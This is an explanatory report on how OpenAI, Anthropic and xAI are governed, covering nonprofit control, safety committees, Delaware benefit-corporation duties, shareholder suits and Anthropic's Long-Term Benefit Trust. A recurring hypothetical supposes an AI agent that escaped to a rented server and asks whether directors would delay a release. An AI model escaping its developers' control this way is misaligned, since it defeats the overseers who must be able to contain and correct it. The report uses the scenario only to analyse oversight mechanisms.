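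Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had settled a question of fact. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

The standing decision could help other donors, though it comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges. It would help only those who gave money for a specific purpose and noticed a breach in time to sue. The time limit is a serious obstacle when an organisation changes gradually, because each step may look too minor to justify a lawsuit. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a comparable case.

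Musk's position shows why the law limits donors' right to sue. If he had won, the ruling might have crippled his company's largest rival. A donor may sincerely care about a charity's mission and also profit if the charity loses in court, and a judge can't easily separate the two motives.

Musk lost his lawsuit, but it revealed much that a private company can normally keep confidential. Kolter's testimony about the two delays came out at the trial, and the court filings include Microsoft's profit caps and Brockman's notes.

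### Whether the officials secured real control

Jennings said her office had obtained a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Delaware senator Chris Coons praised the deal for leaving a nonprofit in charge while giving the company room to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Without the officials' intervention, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with its first plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no power to halt a model.

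The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, although investors and staff forced it to take him back. Kolter's testimony has since weakened the claim further.

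Not For Private Gain took a position between the two. It called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but described the safety powers that survived it as important and worth enforcing.

The legal powers look real, but it is less clear that the people who hold them would use them effectively. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the corporation's directors for neglecting safety, but as of September 2026 all of them except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The attorneys general are more independent, but they depend on OpenAI for information and have many other charities to supervise.

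### What would happen if OpenAI listed

A public listing wouldn't by itself remove the attorneys general's power, because that power comes from the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. The nonprofit would keep the right to choose directors as long as it held its Class N shares. OpenAI would need the nonprofit's written approval to let public shareholders vote on directors, and the nonprofit would have to warn California before giving up its own rights. The nonprofit's board could still decide to give them up, perhaps because banks advised that investors would pay more for shares that carried a vote on directors.

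A public share price would make the foundation's financial conflict more visible. If the March 2026 funding round diluted all existing stakes proportionally, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. A 10% fall in the share price after a safety delay would cost it about $19 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The directors who decide on the delay must ignore shareholders' financial interests, even though the foundation is one of the largest shareholders.

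Going public could also make the nonprofit's control easier to check. OpenAI would probably have to describe the safety committee's powers in its prospectus, and might have to file the contract that grants them. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contractual rights would both survive an IPO. Investors would need to know this before buying, because a committee they couldn't elect might be able to stop OpenAI from releasing its most profitable model.

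## Public benefit corporations and trusts that choose directors

Two state officials oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, but Anthropic has no equivalent oversight. Anthropic relies on its status as a public benefit corporation, which OpenAI also has, and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Both predate Anthropic's listing, which changed who can use them and how much outsiders know about them.

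### What Delaware requires

The directors' balancing duty comes from the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code. The statute also requires the company to name in its charter at least one specific benefit to people other than its shareholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is responsible AI development for the long-term good of humanity.

The company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement covers the objectives the board chose, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an overall assessment. Unless the charter requires it, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

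A private developer could therefore show the statement only to its investors. A listed company has so many shareholders that its statement would be unlikely to stay secret. Even so, California requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its mission.

A company can drop its benefit status by amending its charter, which under Delaware's general rules takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes. Under Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed approval from two thirds of its voting shares to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. Delaware abolished both requirements in 2020.

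### Why the duty permits more than it compels

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that public benefit corporation status is not enough, because it lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

Delaware's statute protects directors. The public benefit doesn't give them a duty to members of the public, so someone harmed by an AI model can't sue them for striking the wrong balance. Directors satisfy their duties to shareholders when they strike that balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with $25 billion of stock can vote on whether to delay a model.

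Under the statute, directors' failure to balance interests also isn't bad faith or disloyalty if they have no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies usually exempt their directors from damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty, so the directors of a public benefit corporation could get the balance wrong without owing damages.

Suppose the imaginary listed developer becomes a public benefit corporation. Its board hears about the agent that escaped to a rented server and reads the engineers' case for a three-month delay. It would almost certainly be lawful for the directors to approve the delay because it protects the public, or to reject it because the next model will help medical researchers and a less careful rival is about to release something similar.

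Directors of an ordinary corporation, like those of a public benefit corporation, could approve a delay for safety by arguing that a serious accident would hurt the business. Benefit status matters most when that argument fails because the harm would fall mainly on other people and the delay would cost shareholders more than they could gain from it.

Public benefit status also matters when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect users. At Anthropic and OpenAI, though, a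 buyer would first have to get past the founders or the nonprofit.

### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

| Company and price | Stake needed to sue |
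|---|---|
| OpenAI at $730 billion, before its March 2026 funding | $14.6 billion |
| OpenAI at $852 billion, after that funding | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic at $88.91 a share (20 November 2026) | $2 million, or about 22,500 shares |
| Anthropic at $106.45 a share (30 November 2026) | $2 million, or about 18,800 shares |

Zinner is the source for the price on 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading. If Anthropic had stayed private at its IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the required 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion. Its listing cut the required stake to $2 million, a 15,000-fold reduction. A listing changes most other levers less than this. Thousands of pension funds, charities and wealthy individuals could now meet the threshold alone, and smaller shareholders could meet it together.

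At OpenAI, the foundation and Microsoft clearly own the required $14.6 billion in shares, and SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia probably do too. All of these except the foundation are investors with commercial reasons to want new models quickly. Employees could pool their shares, but it would take about 1,460 people with $10 million each to reach the required amount.

Anthropic's trust agreement sets a much higher bar for shareholders who want to enforce the trust itself. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, they need at least 10% of the voting power, not counting the founders' special share or any shares that trustees own. They must have held that stake for a year and keep it until the case ends. If about two thirds of Anthropic's shares carry votes, the stake would have cost roughly $100 billion at the offer price. Nobody who bought in the public offering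 can qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting these requirements, but they are also the parties most likely to have broken it.

### Whether a suit over the balance could succeed

No Delaware court appears to have found directors of a public benefit corporation liable for failing to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. One obstacle is that courts defer to directors' decisions about that balance. The ordinary rules for derivative suits also apply, so someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November can't bring a derivative suit over anything that happened the previous July.

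Suppose a pension fund with $3 million of shares sues the imaginary developer's directors for rejecting the delay. The fund gets the board minutes, which show a two-hour discussion with the engineers. The fund would probably lose, because the directors made an informed decision.

If the minutes showed that the directors approved the release without asking about safety, the fund would have a much better case. But if managers never told the board about the agent, the directors made no decision about the balance, so the fund would have to bring a Caremark claim, which requires proof that they acted in bad faith.

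The fund's strongest case would involve a conflict of interest, such as directors who would receive bonuses if the model was released on time. A court could then award damages or order the board to reconsider. Delaware's courts can hear urgent cases within weeks, but the fund would have to know about the decision before the release, and it would more likely find out months afterwards.

Shareholders can also use the same provision to challenge a board for being too cautious. The directors' duty covers shareholders' financial interests, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that the board ignored those interests when it delayed a model. The deferential test would protect those directors too. The lower threshold at a listed company therefore mostly lets more shareholders bring weak cases, though even a weak case might uncover documents or lead directors to keep better records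 of why they released a model.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic designed the trust to give directors a reason to take the balancing duty seriously. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They elect directors using the trust's single Class T share, which they can't sell. These directors vote on company business like any others, and the trustees can't dictate their votes, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

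Lichtenberg listed four trustees in October 2026, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined that month.

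Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was no longer a trustee. When the company filed to go public, half of the trustees had served for less than five months.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic describes such expertise as part of the trust's purpose. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees can ask specialists for technical advice, and people with careers outside the AI industry may find it easier to disagree with Anthropic. But to ask the right questions about an escaped agent, they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

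Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### What the listing changed

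According to Ortutay's account of the filing, the trust chooses three of Anthropic's directors on its own and nominates a fourth. It can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. News reports usually say instead that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

| | Shortly before the listing | After the listing |
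|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | Four of seven | Three, plus a fourth that needs the nominating committee's consent |
| Other three seats | Two elected by ordinary shareholders, one by investors with preferred shares | Elected in the general vote, where the founders have a majority |
| Who can override the trust | A large majority of shareholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
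| Trust agreement | Secret | Public |

The seventh director could decide any vote in which the trust's three directors disagree with the other three. The trust may therefore have a majority only as long as the founders accept its choice.

The trust did not always fill the majority of board seats it was entitled to. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The vacancy left the board split evenly between the trust's directors and the other directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie. The trust's directors could therefore have been outvoted for more than four months.

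Anthropic also changed who could override the trust. Its lawyers described the original rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees could agree on changes with shareholders or, before the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe to protect shareholders and made the required majority grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

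If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, founders and employees can now overrule the trust, which previously took a large majority of shareholders. This is presumably one of the few matters on which employees' Class E shares can vote. The change helps protect the trust from investors who want faster growth, but not from the founders. Employees might refuse to back the founders, as OpenAI's staff refused to back their board in 2023, though OpenAI's staff were siding with the chief executive.

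Outsiders can now at least read the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept secret from the trust's announcement in 2023 until it filed to go public. The LessWrong post was written less than three weeks before the filing, so its claim that shareholders had some way to dissolve the trust was a guess. Anthropic had to publish its charter in Delaware while it was private, but the agreement governing the trustees became public only because of the listing.

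### Choosing directors and stopping a release

The trust is best known for its power over who runs Anthropic, but accounts differ on whether it can also stop the company from releasing a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, said the trust could stop company decisions. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that it could delay or stop a release, but also quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, as saying that the trustees lack "any decision-making authority over day to day decisions".

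The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for managing catastrophic risks, may explain part of the disagreement. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. But when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

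Anthropic's trust has a veto in some cases. For example, if Anthropic wanted to release a model after an agent escaped, it would need the trustees' approval if it argued that rivals' agents were escaping anyway, but might not if it argued that it had fixed the problem. The veto comes from a company policy, which Anthropic can revise more easily than its charter.

In other cases, the trustees would have to work through the board. Suppose the imaginary developer had Anthropic's structure and its chief executive decided against the three-month delay. The trustees would first need to hear about the escaped agent. Anthropic has to give its trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but this doesn't seem to cover ordinary releases. Once they knew, the trustees could urge the directors they had chosen to vote for a delay, but they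 would need at least one more director to agree.

If their own directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but that would take time, and the company could easily release the model before the new directors met. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on a release.

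OpenAI's safety committee has a more direct power, because it can order a halt without replacing anyone. So on paper, OpenAI, which is privately held, gives its overseers more power over a particular release than Anthropic, which is publicly listed, though Anthropic could adopt a similar committee and stay listed. OpenAI has also separated its two boards a little more since September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

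### The Ben & Jerry's argument against guardians

Some scholars think that strong guardians can be worse for a mission than weak ones. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, made this argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarised the paper and interviewed Fried. The argument runs roughly as follows:

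1. A company appoints guardians who can override its owners for the sake of a mission, and makes them hard to remove.
2. The guardians don't pay for their decisions, so sooner or later they make one that costs the owners a great deal.
3. The owners use whatever other power they have to reverse the decision and weaken the guardians.
4. The mission ends up worse off than if the guardians had held back.

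When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence to sell its ice cream in Israel, because the licensee also sold it in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever objected. Customers organised boycotts, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings.

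In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which the independent board had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

Gioino reported that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week of the dispute and more than a fifth over six months. Only part of the fall can be the guardians' fault, because Unilever also warned that first week that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and near the end of the six months investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a healthcare business. Still, a board responsible for about 2% of Unilever's sales caused trouble for the whole company, so the second premise is plausible.

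OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits the third premise well. Microsoft and the staff had the power to reverse Altman's dismissal and did so. Fried argued that the directors achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. He thinks the directors of OpenAI's foundation are no more constrained today. He also wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen its terms if those terms would lower the price of an IPO.

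The fourth premise is the weakest. To show that guardians backfired, Fried and Reiter need to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Ben & Jerry's would presumably have kept selling ice cream in the occupied territories if it had no independent board, which is also how the dispute ended. Altman would have remained OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 without the nonprofit board, as he did anyway. In both cases the guardians lost the dispute, along with influence they might have used later, but it is much harder to show that they made the original problem worse.

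Failures are also easier to see than successes. Ben & Jerry's board worked with Unilever for about 20 years before the two had their first major public fight, and outsiders don't know how many decisions the board improved in that time. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, which stayed secret until the Musk trial. Gioino counted only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, including Anthropic, so one or two hidden successes could change the conclusion.

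The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that guardians should have narrower powers and more support. A committee that delays a model for six weeks costs investors little and gives staff no reason to revolt, whereas dismissing a popular chief executive without explanation puts the whole company at risk. Fried and Reiter could answer that guardians exist for the rare cases when a short delay isn't enough, and that investors and staff will fight hardest in those cases. Nothing at Anthropic has tested this yet.

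In June, when a supermajority of investors could still end the trust, Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could dismiss the trustees, which he expected to keep the trustees from going too far. If founders and employees now have that power, the trustees still have a reason to be moderate, but they have to worry more about upsetting management than about upsetting investors. The trust is then less likely to be brought down by a financial disaster for investors, but it is also a weaker check on the founders.

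### How xAI gave up its benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024, the company had dropped that status without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on xAI's state filings.

Musk controlled xAI, so a shareholder vote was unlikely to stop him from dropping its public benefit corporation status. The case shows that the status offers little protection when the person in control no longer wants it. Outsiders couldn't object because xAI was private and they didn't know about the change for more than a year. A listed company would have had to announce the proposal to its shareholders before the vote.

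Anthropic's founders have enough votes to win an ordinary shareholder vote on dropping its public benefit status, but the board has to propose the change first. The directors chosen by the trust could refuse to propose it if the seventh director sided with them. Stokel-Walker described Anthropic's structure as very hard to change because several groups have to agree. At OpenAI, the nonprofit would have to consent and notify California beforehand. At both companies, the body that chooses directors protects the legal purpose better than Delaware law does.

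### How much room Anthropic's purpose leaves

"Responsible" development for humanity's "long-term benefit" could justify very different decisions. Anthropic could hold back a model because it might be dangerous, or release it because a careful company has to keep up with its rivals to influence how the industry develops.

Experts interviewed around the time of the listing mostly thought the purpose gave Anthropic wide discretion. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She thought competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might tempt American developers to loosen their own. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley are so sure their work is good for humanity that they might not ask how to measure the benefit.

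Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund could do a great deal of good, but donations are much easier to count than avoided accidents, so the board's public benefit reports could look impressive even in years when the company's safety work went badly.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said that the trust and the founders hold the real power over Anthropic, and that people either trust them to balance society's interests properly or don't. A former employee doubted that the trust had any meaningful power.

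Gadinis was more hopeful about a public listing. He expected investors to ask many questions and Anthropic to answer more of them than the law requires, because it wants their trust. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed when it has to publish so little. An analyst on one of Anthropic's quarterly calls could now ask whether the trustees have ever opposed a release, and other investors would hear if the company declined to answer.
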